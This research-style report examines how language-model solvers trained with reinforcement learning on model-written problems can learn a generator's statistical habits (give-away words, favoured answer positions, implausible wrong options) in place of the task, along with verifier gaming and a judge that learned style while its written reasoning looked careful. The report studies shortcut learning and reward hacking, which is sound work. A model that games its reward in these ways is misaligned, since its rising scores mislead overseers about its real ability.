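# Solvers that exploit the statistical habits of a problem generator instead of solving the task

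## What does it mean to learn the problem generator instead of the task?

Language models increasingly train on problems that another language model, or the same one, has written. The model that writes the problems (the generator) has habits, such as using some phrasings, kinds of input and answers more often than others. When a habit correlates with the right answer, the model rewarded for answering (the solver) can earn reward by learning the habit instead of the task. The pattern it learns holds only for that generator's problems, so its score rises while its ability at arithmetic or programming does not improve.

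Researchers usually treat this as a form of shortcut learning. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a paper on security training for AI agents, describes shortcut learning as reliance on spurious correlations instead of meaning. Its examples are image classifiers that rely on texture, question-answering models that rely on word overlap, and text classifiers that rely on length. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), a study that plants misreadings of coding tasks in a model and tests whether further training removes them, gives a description that fits model-written problems better. In this description, the model adopts a rule that is consistent with the training data but fails elsewhere.

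Studies have cleanly demonstrated the effect on fixed, machine-written datasets. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning on model-written problems. Several results are consistent with the effect, but no published study appears to have isolated a stylistic shortcut in such a model.

### The training loop

The setup discussed here builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares a model's final answer with a stored one and rewards a match. Nobody grades the reasoning. People usually supply the problems and the answers, but here a model supplies the problems.

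1. The generator writes a problem.
2. Something fixes the answer, or the test, that will decide the solver's reward. This is the answer key.
3. The solver samples several answers to the problem, each with its own reasoning.
4. Each answer that matches the key earns 1, and each of the others earns 0.
5. An update to the solver's weights makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

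A common algorithm for the update, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of ten answers match the key, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each matching answer gets a weight of +0.82 and each of the others gets −1.22. If all ten match, or none does, every weight is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. Designers therefore want problems that the solver gets right some of the time, and some systems keep only problems whose solve rate lies between fixed limits (the pass band).

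The weight applies to the whole response, including the reasoning. A response gets +0.82 whether it reached 12 by doing the algebra or because this generator's answers are so often 12.

When the generator also learns, typically from how often the solver succeeds, the arrangement is a form of self-play. *LongZero* (2026), which applies the idea to long documents, compares three such systems and mentions later versions for games and agents. The systems differ most in what they check answers against.

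In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use one model as both generator and solver, and a Python interpreter to supply the answer key. The problems come from triplets of a program, an input and the program's output. In a deduction task, the generator writes the program and the input, Python runs them to get the output, and the solver has to predict that output. In an abduction task, the solver gets the program and the output and has to find any input that produces it. In an induction task, the solver gets half of a set of input-output pairs with a short description, and has to write a program that also fits the hidden half. The hidden half is meant to discourage one shortcut, which is to write a program that lists the visible cases in if-else branches. Python also screens out programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or return different outputs on two runs. The generator's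 reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds.

An interpreter can't check the answer to a mathematics question written in ordinary prose, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's most common answer as the key. It starts two models, a "Challenger" and a "Solver", from the same base and trains them in turn. The Challenger produces 8,000 candidate questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. A question stays in the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the key. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match, so it is highest when half of them do. *R-Zero* then subtracts a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the same batch.

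Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, give the generator only a prompt with a topic, such as algebra word problems. They considered having the generator supply the answer too, but decided against it because the generator and solver share the same weights, so there is no reason to trust one over the other. For arithmetic and algebra, they take a majority vote over the solver's answers. For programming, where checking a solution is easier than writing one, the generator writes five unit tests along with the problem, and the solver's reward is the fraction its program passes.

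All three systems raise scores on tests that their generators did not write. Zhao and colleagues' two main models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics after practising only on code. Huang and colleagues report 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks for a model with four billion parameters. So shortcuts cannot be the whole of what these solvers learn. But a higher score leaves open what produced it, and Chen and colleagues ran a control that makes the point nicely. On linear equations, self-play took their model from 44% to 60%. A run that rewarded the solver merely for putting its answer in the right format reached 55%, which is about two thirds of the gain. (On three-digit multiplication the same control explains much less: 79% at the start, 83% with the format reward, 95% with self-play.)

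### Artifacts and shortcuts

Let x be a problem and y the answer that earns the reward. The solver trains on pairs (x, y) drawn from a joint distribution G. Human-written problems and their answers follow a joint distribution H. Assume for now that the answers in both distributions are correct.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) analyzes Absolute Zero and concludes that it is essentially ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards over whatever distribution of tasks the generator induces. That distribution reflects the generator's habits and every filter between the generator and the solver, including the pass band.

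There is also no single G. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several current models write 1,000 queries each without any starting examples, then compared the queries in a shared semantic space. The queries differed markedly between models, which Yu and colleagues attribute to what each model had absorbed in pretraining. They also estimated the effective number of distinct kinds of query. The two models they single out as most diverse scored 12.0 and 11.1, while a pool of just 175 seed tasks scored 20.0. The comparison covers only the content of general queries, so it does not show that anything in their wording gives the answer away.

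The accuracy acc(f, D) is the share of problems from a distribution D on which a rule f gives the same answer as the key. A feature φ(x) of a problem x is an artifact if some rule that uses only φ(x) beats chance under G and loses some or all of that advantage under H. A shortcut is a rule the solver has learned that earns reward by using an artifact.

The comparison with H largely determines what counts as an artifact. The two factors in a multiplication problem predict the product under any distribution, so they are not an artifact. An artifact can be trivial. If option C is right 40% of the time under G and 25% under H, "always answer C" qualifies, and the solver doesn't need to read the question. Because H is an imperfect stand-in for the task, the definition misses any habit that human authors share with the generator. Such a habit predicts answers equally well under G and H, though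 it is no more a part of the task than the others.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the problems are multiple-choice questions with four options. Under G, the longest option is correct 70% of the time, perhaps because the generator writes the true statement in more detail than the three false ones. Under H, the longest option is correct 30% of the time. A solver that ignores length scores 50% on both.

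If a solver that always picks the longest option replaces it, the score rises from 50% to 70% on the generator's questions (G) but falls from 50% to 30% on human-written questions (H). Training that measures progress by reward on G records only the gain, and does so without rewarding any incorrect answers.

A solver that uses the shortcut on every question is an extreme case, and probably an unlikely one. Suppose the honest solver scores 50% because it can answer a third of the questions and guesses on the rest (⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = ½). Now suppose it picks the longest option only where it would have guessed. If the longest option is correct equally often among the questions it can answer and the rest, it scores ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.7 = 80% on G and ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.3, or a little over 53%, on H, which is about three points higher than before. A shortcut therefore doesn't always lower the score on human-written problems,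 and can even raise it slightly.

### What else looks like this from outside

Rising reward with little to show for it elsewhere has at least three other causes.

The answer key may be wrong, and the solver may learn its errors. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 of their Challenger's questions after each of three rounds and compared the voted answers with GPT-4o's, which they assumed to be right. Agreement fell from 79% to 69% to 63% as the questions got harder. Chen and colleagues print a sample that shows what such an error can look like. Given 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, the solver calculates that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, keeps only the 3, and ends at 235. This one sample does not show how the vote went, but if most of the solver's answers drop the fraction, then dropping it is rewarded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing inside the loop would correct a mistake the model makes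 consistently.

Model-written tests can have the same problem. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* cites a comparison in which tests caught 14% of the code's faults when written after the code and 25% when written independently. The tests written after the code caught fewer because they repeated its faults. A solver trained against such tests learns those faults.

A solver that drops fractions is still doing the sum, but with a false rule of arithmetic. It works through the whole problem each time, and would do the same on a human-written problem. Without the proviso that the key is right, the definition of an artifact would cover this case too, because "compute the answer, dropping fractions" predicts the key under G and fails under H.

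The solver may also exploit regularities in the checker's mistakes through the way it writes its answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies self-play in which the same kind of model as the one being trained judges its answers without a reference solution. Over five rounds, the judge's score stayed near 0.9, while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed (+0.024 ± 0.035). When the experimenters instead rewarded an exact match with the true answer, using the same algorithm and data, the score inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 0.03. That remedy does not help against the longest-option rule, because the answers rewarded under that rule are already correct.

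The terminology is unsettled. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) uses "shortcut" for an answer that passes the verifier even though the model has not worked out the intended rule, which this report calls an attack on the checker. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses "shortcut reasoning" for exploiting defects in either the training data or the verifier. Its experiments train a model with such defects until its reward exceeds that of a model trained without them, by which point the first model has learned the loophole and lost reasoning ability. This is good evidence that reward can rise while skill falls under reinforcement learning. But because the experimenters planted the loopholes, it is little evidence of how often a generator's own habits would create one.

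The remaining look-alike is narrow skill, which is real ability that covers only the kinds of problem the generator writes. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of puzzles about chickens and rabbits and puzzles about cars and wheels, which are worded very differently but solved by nearly the same procedure. A generator can produce thousands of such puzzles, and a check on wording would pass them as varied. A solver that practises on them learns the procedure and can easily solve a human-written puzzle of that kind, but it learns little else.

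This report is about shortcuts, but it also has to cover narrow skill, because scores on human-written problems cannot distinguish the two. In the invented example, the solver that fell back on the longest option went from 50% to 80% on G and from 50% to a little over 53% on H. Another solver might ignore length but master one type of question, going from 50% to 100% on that type and staying at 50% on everything else. If that type makes up 60% of G and one fifteenth of H, this solver also scores 80% on G and a little over 53% on H. Rewriting the generator's questions so that all the options have the same length would distinguish the two solvers, because the one with the shortcut would drop back to 50% while the one with the narrow skill would stay at 80%.

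## What regularities do language models leave in the problems they write, and can a solver win on them alone?

The rule "pick the longest option" was an invented example. Real generators leave several kinds of regularities, and for some of these, researchers have measured how well a classifier performs using the regularity alone.

Showing that generated text has a regularity does not show that a solver can profit from it. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) compared model-written and human-written text of five kinds, from task labels to free prose. They distinguished first-order effects (differences in the text itself) from second-order effects (differences in the models trained on it) and reported both, though they describe their work as a preliminary search for anomalies. Most of the examples listed below are first-order findings.

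### Kinds of artifact

The simplest artifact is a word that appears mostly with one answer. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4 photo captions and asked for three new captions for each: one definitely true of the same photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. Of the new captions containing "swimming", 92% were false. A solver sorting these captions can therefore label any caption with that word as false and usually be right, without knowing what the photo shows.

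The word is often part of a stock phrase that the generator reuses. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's captions. The phrase is an easy way to make a caption false, because most people in photos are doing something they could not do in a pool. Given two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote that two women are swimming in a pool. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, repeated "sitting on a bench" just as often.

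In multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct option is another regularity. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that when models wrote such questions, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B for the correct answer, Gemini models favoured B and C, and nearly all models used D too rarely. When the experimenters asked for four options without letters, the models put the correct one first more often. These models are fairly recent, so the habit has persisted through some years of model improvements. It is also the easiest artifact to remove, since a program can shuffle the options after the model writes them.

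Open-ended math problems have no answer options, so the equivalent of a position bias would be a skew in the final answers, perhaps toward small whole numbers. A solver that always answers 12 is correct only as often as 12 is the answer, so it would probably score much lower than one that always chooses B on multiple-choice problems. The skew might still help a solver choose between two candidate answers, but none of the measurements in this section covers that case.

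Length is a less clear signal in real data than in the invented example. HellaSwag, a dataset from 2019, asks for the most sensible ending to a short text. The right ending comes from a human-written source, and a language model wrote the three wrong ones. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found that the right ending is the longest in only 23% of the questions. A solver therefore could not gain over the whole dataset by learning to prefer length, and always picking the longest ending would do slightly worse than guessing. They also found that a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, chose correctly 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise. This difference probably comes from the model's scoring, which tends to favour longer texts.

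Wrong options are more useful to a solver when they look wrong without the question. One HellaSwag ending recommends a choice of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Newer models write better prose, but they still write such options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test with new wrong options written by a language model. The new options lowered scores, as intended, but some were implausible and others were actually correct.

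An option can also stand out merely by differing from the rest. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and a solver could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. (It could also work out that the missing question must be about recycling, which is much closer to answering it properly.)

Some problems contain their own answer. DebugBench is a collection of 4,253 working programs into which GPT-4 inserted faults. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) reports a comment in the collection that reads "Here is the bug". A solver can locate that fault from the comment alone, but still has to write the repair if the task asks for one.

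Other faults come with details that are there only because the author knew about the fault. In one program, the fault is a string without its closing quotation mark. The variable is called unclosedString, and its value begins "bug introduction". In another, the word "bug" is in the middle of an expression. A solver could learn to look for such words, but the rule would be nearly useless on ordinary code, whose author did not intend the mistake.

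Szalontai and colleagues give examples of these marks but don't count them, so it is hard to say how much a solver would gain from them. They do report that 832 (59%) of the 1,414 faulty Python programs in DebugBench do not parse, so Python rejects them before running a single line. A solver trained on these programs might get very good at fixing syntax errors, but that would be a narrow skill rather than a shortcut, because the repairs would be real.

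### Solving a two-sentence problem from one sentence

Proebsting and Poliak then tested whether such regularities are enough by themselves. They used natural language inference, a task in which the solver decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so a solver that sees only the hypothesis should have to guess and be right about a third of the time.

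The human-written version of the task is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Its makers used photo captions as premises and paid crowd workers to write true, possible and false captions, which became the entailed, neutral and contradicting hypotheses. Earlier research had found that the labels can be predicted from the workers' hypotheses alone. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this is also true of hypotheses written by language models. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B the workers' instructions, with a small change to the output format, and collected 133,629 training pairs from each model.

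They also checked 300 pairs per dataset by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% of SNLI's. They dropped a fourth generator, PaLM 2, after agreeing with 77% of its labels. GPT-4's labels were therefore about as good as SNLI's human labels, so a high score on its data can't come mainly from learning its labeling errors.

Proebsting and Poliak then removed the premises and trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. One classifier, BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classification, scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the crowd workers'. Of the generators, GPT-4 had the most accurate labels, but they were also the easiest to guess, so checking them for errors would not have revealed this flaw.

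The second classifier, Naive Bayes, uses only which words a hypothesis contains and ignores their order. It still scored 92%, 85% and 80% on the three models' hypotheses, and 64% on the human ones. To find the words responsible, Proebsting and Poliak computed for every word w and label l

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

which is the share of w's occurrences that fall in hypotheses with label l. They call w a give-away word if this share is at least 0.8 for some label. A rare word cannot do much for the overall score however reliable it is, so they ranked the give-away words by frequency.

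The models differ from the crowd workers most in how often they use give-away words. They use fewer different ones, but repeat them far more. The most frequent give-away word for entailment in SNLI is "Humans", with 128 occurrences. In GPT-4's data it is "person", with 11,764, and in Mistral's it is "There", with 16,707. The kinds of word are similar because both people and models tend to write an entailed hypothesis by making the premise vaguer ("activity", "outdoors"), a neutral one by adding a purpose or a relationship ("win", "friends"), and a contradiction by using a negation or an activity that rules out the one in the photo.

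Two words predict many of the labels in Mistral's data. "There" signals entailment 99% of the time, and capitalized "The" signals contradiction 81% of the time over 38,491 occurrences. A solver could answer "entailment" when it sees "There", "contradiction" when it sees "The", and "neutral" otherwise. These counts imply that it would be right at least 63% of the time if the three labels are equally common and neither word occurs more than once in a hypothesis.

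Proebsting and Poliak gave a Naive Bayes classifier only the n most informative words, which they chose with a chi-squared test. With ten words, the classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Some of the give-away words that Proebsting and Poliak list come from the examples in the instructions. The prompt illustrates a true caption with "There are animals outdoors", a possible one with puppies running "to catch a stick", and a false one with "The pets are sitting on a couch". "There" became a give-away for entailment in GPT-4's and Mistral's data, "catch" for neutral in Llama's, and "The", "sitting" and "couch" for contradiction in Mistral's. Language models often copy features of the examples in their prompts, and here the same examples preceded every caption. The crowd workers who wrote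 SNLI had the examples too, and "couch" is also a give-away there, but it occurs 477 times, compared with 2,330 in Mistral's data. The workers were also advised not to reuse the same sentence, which a model could not do because it started afresh with each caption.

The artifacts are partly shared between generators. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), gives the accuracy of each BERT classifier on each set of hypotheses, again without the premises:

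| Training hypotheses | Tested on crowd workers' | Tested on Llama's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama's | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral's | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4's | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The accuracy of the classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses falls from 96% to 65% on the human-written ones. Guessing would get a third of the labels right, so the classifier loses about half of its advantage over guessing. The lost half fits the definition of an artifact, but the definition doesn't cover the remaining half, which comes from habits GPT-4 shares with the crowd workers.

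In the top row, a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses does better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new hypotheses by the same pool of people (72%). GPT-4 seems to follow the human heuristics more consistently than humans do. Proebsting and Poliak found no sign that GPT-4 had copied SNLI sentences. Its hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label, and they differed in meaning too in a manual review of thousands of examples.

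Based on the table, a solver that learned only the giveaways in Llama's problems would still score 81% on GPT-4's, so a good score on another model's problems is weak evidence that a solver can do the task.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about self-play. Proebsting and Poliak used one prompt with fixed examples and didn't filter the output, and a more careful pipeline might have removed many of the words that give away the label. The generators date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a replication with newer ones. BERT also saw only the hypotheses, so its score measures how well they predict the label on their own, not how much a solver given both sentences would rely on them. Finally, a single word can be a strong clue in this task because there are only three possible labels, but it is unlikely to give away the answer to an algebra problem.

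### Filtering against a classifier

An obvious remedy is to discard whatever a shallow classifier can detect. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used this method to build a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday events. Each question gives a video caption and the start of the next one, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the solver chooses among four endings. The right ending is normally the real continuation. In this example, she sets her fingers on the keys. A language model wrote the other endings, including one in which she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

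In this design, people usually wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so any difference between human and machine prose is a clue. In Proebsting and Poliak's data, by contrast, one model wrote the hypotheses for all three labels, and in self-play the generator writes the whole problem. SWAG's results are therefore better evidence of how well a solver can exploit a stylistic difference than of how often a self-play generator would create one.

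Zellers and colleagues called their method adversarial filtering. It works as follows.

1. A language model, in this case a small recurrent network, writes 1,023 different wrong endings for each context. Nine of them form the context's initial set.
2. The procedure splits the contexts at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%), and trains a classifier on the training part to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
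3. In the test part, it looks for easy wrong endings, which are those that the classifier scores below the real ending.
4. For each context, it replaces two easy endings with unused ones that the classifier scores higher.
5. It makes a new random split, trains a new classifier and repeats the steps until accuracy stops falling.

The fresh split stops the procedure from finding endings that defeat only one particular classifier. An ending has to be hard for a classifier trained on other contexts.

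The classifier combined four models meant to detect only style. One used the endings' lengths and how predictable the text was to a language model. The other three used the average of the word vectors, short word sequences, and patterns of common words and parts of speech. Their combined accuracy began at about 60% and fell close to chance. Crowd workers then removed generated endings that were gibberish or too sensible. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

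BERT appeared within months and scored over 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how by training and testing it on altered versions of the questions. Guessing would give 25%. BERT scored 86.7% on intact questions, 74.8% when given only the endings, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled.

So BERT could get about four fifths of its advantage over guessing from the endings alone, and more than half from just the words in them, without context or grammar. Some of this may come from meaning rather than style, since a few endings describe things that would be odd in any context. But it is hard to see how a solver could work out from a list of shuffled words what a woman at a piano will do next. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT mostly learned the dataset's stylistic patterns during training. Consistent with this, BERT needed only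 64 examples to match the previous best model but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy.

SWAG's filter had reduced its four models to chance accuracy, but BERT could still detect artifacts in the endings. Zellers and colleagues therefore reran the filter on SWAG-style endings with BERT-Large as the classifier. Its accuracy in a four-way choice stalled at roughly 75% on endings from the old generator, but fell below 30% on endings from OpenAI's first GPT model.

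Filtering stalls because it can only select from the candidate endings it is given. If they all carry some mark of the old generator, the classifier will score the replacements as low as the endings they replace, and further rounds don't help. A better generator supplies at least some candidates without a detectable mark.

Longer text gives a language model more chances to leave a regularity. When GPT wrote endings for how-to articles from WikiHow, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to 35% for endings of one sentence, but only to 40% for two sentences and 50% for three.

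### HellaSwag and its own artifacts

Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag with the stronger pair, using GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the filter. It has 70,000 questions, which people answer with 95.6% accuracy. BERT-Large scored 47.3% after training on the dataset.

After training on SWAG, BERT-Large scored 86.7% on SWAG but only 34.6% on HellaSwag, for which a filter had selected wrong endings that BERT-Large found hard to detect. Even after training on HellaSwag itself, the model scored only 46.7% on the same HellaSwag validation questions. The fair comparison is therefore between 46.7% and 34.6%, a gap of about 12 points. Zellers and colleagues took the larger drop from SWAG to HellaSwag as evidence that the model had learned SWAG and not common sense.

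Part of that gap also arises because SWAG contains no WikiHow articles, on which the SWAG-trained model scored 28%, barely above guessing. Training on HellaSwag and testing on SWAG avoids the first problem, because nobody had filtered SWAG against BERT. A model trained this way scored about 15 points lower than one trained on SWAG, but it had not trained on the movie descriptions that SWAG includes. The losses are consistent with dataset-specific shortcuts, but the experiments with missing and shuffled text are much better evidence for them.

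Filtering against BERT also made HellaSwag hard for ESIM+ELMo, an older system that scored 33.3% on it after reaching 59% on SWAG. But a stronger solver could still exploit some patterns that a weaker filter had missed. When Zellers and colleagues filtered WikiHow questions with the smaller BERT-Base, BERT-Large scored 63% on them.

Chizhov and colleagues re-examined HellaSwag using several of the much stronger models available by 2025. When they deleted the context or replaced it with the filler text "Lorem ipsum", about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. That figure includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, so accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters chose the right ending for about 84% of the questions with the context and 62% without it. All ten models in one comparison got the same 18% of the questions right without the context.

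Unlike BERT on SWAG, these models were not specially trained on HellaSwag. They assigned each ending a probability, and the machine-written endings tended to get lower ones. Chizhov and colleagues think memorization of the questions is not the main cause, partly because so many of the unchanged answers were wrong, but they cannot rule it out for models whose training data is secret.

They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the flaws in all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of its labels with human ones. It found grammar or spelling errors in 24.1% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the questions. Each question has three wrong endings, so if errors were independent, about 32% of wrong endings would contain one, which is closer to the rate for right endings. Implausibility is a far better cue. Gemini labelled at least one wrong ending utterly implausible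 in 85.1% of the questions, which on the same assumption means nearly half of all wrong endings, and labelled only 3.2% of the right endings illogical.

Questions written by people can also contain such cues. Chizhov and colleagues ran the same check with another model, Gemma 3 12B, on PIQA, a set of two-option questions by crowd workers about handling physical objects. Gemma scored 86% when shown the question and 77% without it. On Winogrande, where the options are single words, removing the question lowered its score from 59% to 50%, the same as guessing.

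## Why does training on reward pick up a regularity rather than the skill?

Reinforcement learning makes an approach more frequent when it earns more reward than the solver's other attempts. A solver therefore learns to exploit a regularity in the training problems only if doing so earns more reward than its other approaches, which depends partly on how well it can already solve the problems without that shortcut.

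### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a solver has two ways to answer a problem. With probability p it uses a shortcut, which is right with probability a. Otherwise it reasons, and is right with probability b. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the sigmoid of a number t that training can adjust freely. The expected reward is

J = pa + (1 − p)b,

and because the derivative of p with respect to t is p(1 − p),

dJ/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b).

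Reinforcement learning approximates gradient ascent on J, so it raises t, and with it p, whenever a is greater than b.

In the longest-option example, a = 0.7 and b = 0.5 on the generator's problems. A solver that starts at p = 0.1 has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.52. As p rises toward 1, the expected reward approaches 0.70. On human-written problems the shortcut is right only 30% of the time, so the same increase in p lowers the expected score from 0.48 to 0.30.

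Now suppose the solver reasons better, with b = 0.9. The artifact is as strong as before, but a − b is now −0.2, so training lowers p until the solver stops using the shortcut.

However, b is an average over problems. With four options, a solver scores 0.9 if it can answer 13 of every 15 questions and guesses on the other two. A guess is right a quarter of the time, while the longest option on those two is right 70% of the time. If the solver can tell which questions it can't answer, training will favour the shortcut on those questions alone. Its score then rises to 0.96 on the generator's problems and to about 0.91 on human-written ones. If it can't tell, it has to use the shortcut on every question or on none, and it scores higher using it on none.

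*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to a and b in real models, although the choice was between two ways of reasoning, neither of which was a shortcut. Some models answer mathematics questions by writing Python code and predicting its output, because they cannot run it. The table covers three models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column gives the change in code use when training rewarded correct answers.

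| Model | Answers with code before training | Right with code | Right without code | Change in code use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 61% | 28% | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 40% | 62% | Fell |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21% | 40% | Fell |

(For the first model the paper also gives 35% without code, but only 28% fits its overall score of 49.4%.)

In all three models, code use first moved in the direction that the sign of a − b implies. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B it later fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, as the condition implies if b catches up with a. This isn't a strict test, because the problems each model answered with code may have been easier or harder than the rest.

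### What the simple model leaves out

Reinforcement acts only on answers that the solver produces. The factor p(1 − p) captures part of this, because it is tiny when p is near zero. With small, steady steps, raising p from 1% to 10% takes about three and a half times as long as raising it from 10% to 90%. A shortcut that the solver already uses occasionally is therefore much more likely to take over than one it would have to discover by chance.

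Researchers disagree about how far this restriction goes, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. The gap between the original and trained models often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts, which suggests that training mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent. But some long training runs have produced solutions that did not appear when researchers sampled the original model.

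Long training on one generator also lets a solver learn to exploit a weak artifact. Ten thousand problems may require hundreds of different methods but all contain the same artifact, so every batch pushes t in the same direction. In the simple model, a shortcut with an advantage of 0.05 takes four times as long to spread as one with 0.2, but it still spreads if reasoning doesn't improve in the meantime.

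Training is meant to improve reasoning, and it usually does. If b depends on a skill parameter s, then dJ/ds = (1 − p)b′(s), where the factor 1 − p appears because only attempts that use reasoning can improve it. A shortcut that spreads early therefore slows the improvement that would have made reasoning earn more reward than the shortcut.

The training algorithm matters too. GRPO weights each answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem. A limit called the clip typically stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by 20%.

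Training can therefore reinforce a shortcut only on problems where the solver's answers earn different rewards. With ten answers per problem and p = 1%, about 90% of the groups contain no shortcut answer. When p is close to 100%, nearly all ten answers follow the shortcut, so they are right or wrong together. On the 30% of problems where the longest option is wrong, a typical group then earns ten rewards of zero, so every weight is zero and the solver gets almost no correction.

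Vanishing weights can also favor shortcuts earlier in training. Problems that the solver always gets right contribute nothing, so it learns only from problems on which its reasoning is unreliable. It is most likely to learn a shortcut on those problems.

An outcome reward also treats all intermediate steps alike, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Picking the longest option and then adding a plausible derivation therefore gets the same reward as a real derivation.

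### Does the cheapest pattern win?

Li, Sun and Deng (2026) argue more generally, in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, that learning tends to converge on the most "information-efficient" part of the training signal. Learning is fast and carries over to other tasks when that part is the skill, but when it is an irrelevant pattern, the model learns that pattern instead.

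To define efficiency, let Q be the prompt, Y the model's output and S the signal it receives, such as a reward. The mutual information I(Y; S | Q) is the number of bits by which S reduces uncertainty about Y. Next, sort the possible outputs into classes that the task treats alike, such as correct and incorrect, and write [Y] for the class of Y. The chain rule of information theory then gives

I(Y; S | Q) = I([Y]; S | Q) + I(Y; S | [Y], Q).

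The first term on the right is information about the class, and the second is information about which member of the class the output is. A signal's efficiency is the first term's share of the total.

Suppose a problem has 100 acceptable answers. A reward for any correct answer carries up to one bit of information about correctness, with the maximum when the model is right half the time. A signal that records only whether the output matches one particular reference answer carries about 0.08 bits if the model produces that answer 1% of the time. Li and colleagues infer that models learn faster from coarse signals like the first. By the same logic, models should learn even faster from a pattern that is coarser than correctness but happens to correlate with it.

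Li and colleagues found their best evidence by accident, while training a judge model to decide whether solutions in mathematics, code and logic were correct. All the correct solutions in the training data came from Gemini, which writes at length, and all the incorrect ones came from MiMo, which is terse. The judge's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a balanced held-out set levelled off because it had learned to recognize length and style. Its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics. When they rebalanced the sources so that style no longer predicted correctness, the problem disappeared and accuracy began to rise again.

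This comes close to a solver exploiting a generator's style, and the rebalancing is good evidence that style was the cause. But models wrote the solutions that the judge assessed and may not have written the problems, and the artifact came from combining two models' outputs. Li and colleagues give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Li and colleagues call their framework "primarily qualitative" and acknowledge that the decomposition alone doesn't show that models converge on the most efficient pattern. That conclusion also depends on the empirical observation that models trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple patterns first.

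Mutual information also measures only how many bits a pattern carries, not how much computation it takes to extract them. In the judge's training data, a solution's author and its correctness both predicted the label perfectly, so they carried the same information about it. The judge presumably learned style because style takes less computation to detect. In the longest-option example, the skill carries more information than the shortcut, since perfect reasoning would predict the reward every time and length predicts it only 70% of the time. The gradient condition handles this case better because it compares the shortcut with what the solver can do now.

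The account is also consistent with opposite outcomes. Li and colleagues' judge was supposed to learn correctness but learned style, while another judge they cite trained on correctness labels for mathematics alone and then did well on code and logic. The idea that training picks up the easiest pattern first is a plausible summary of how shortcuts arise, but it can't yet predict them, because the framework gives no way to calculate beforehand which pattern will be easier to learn.

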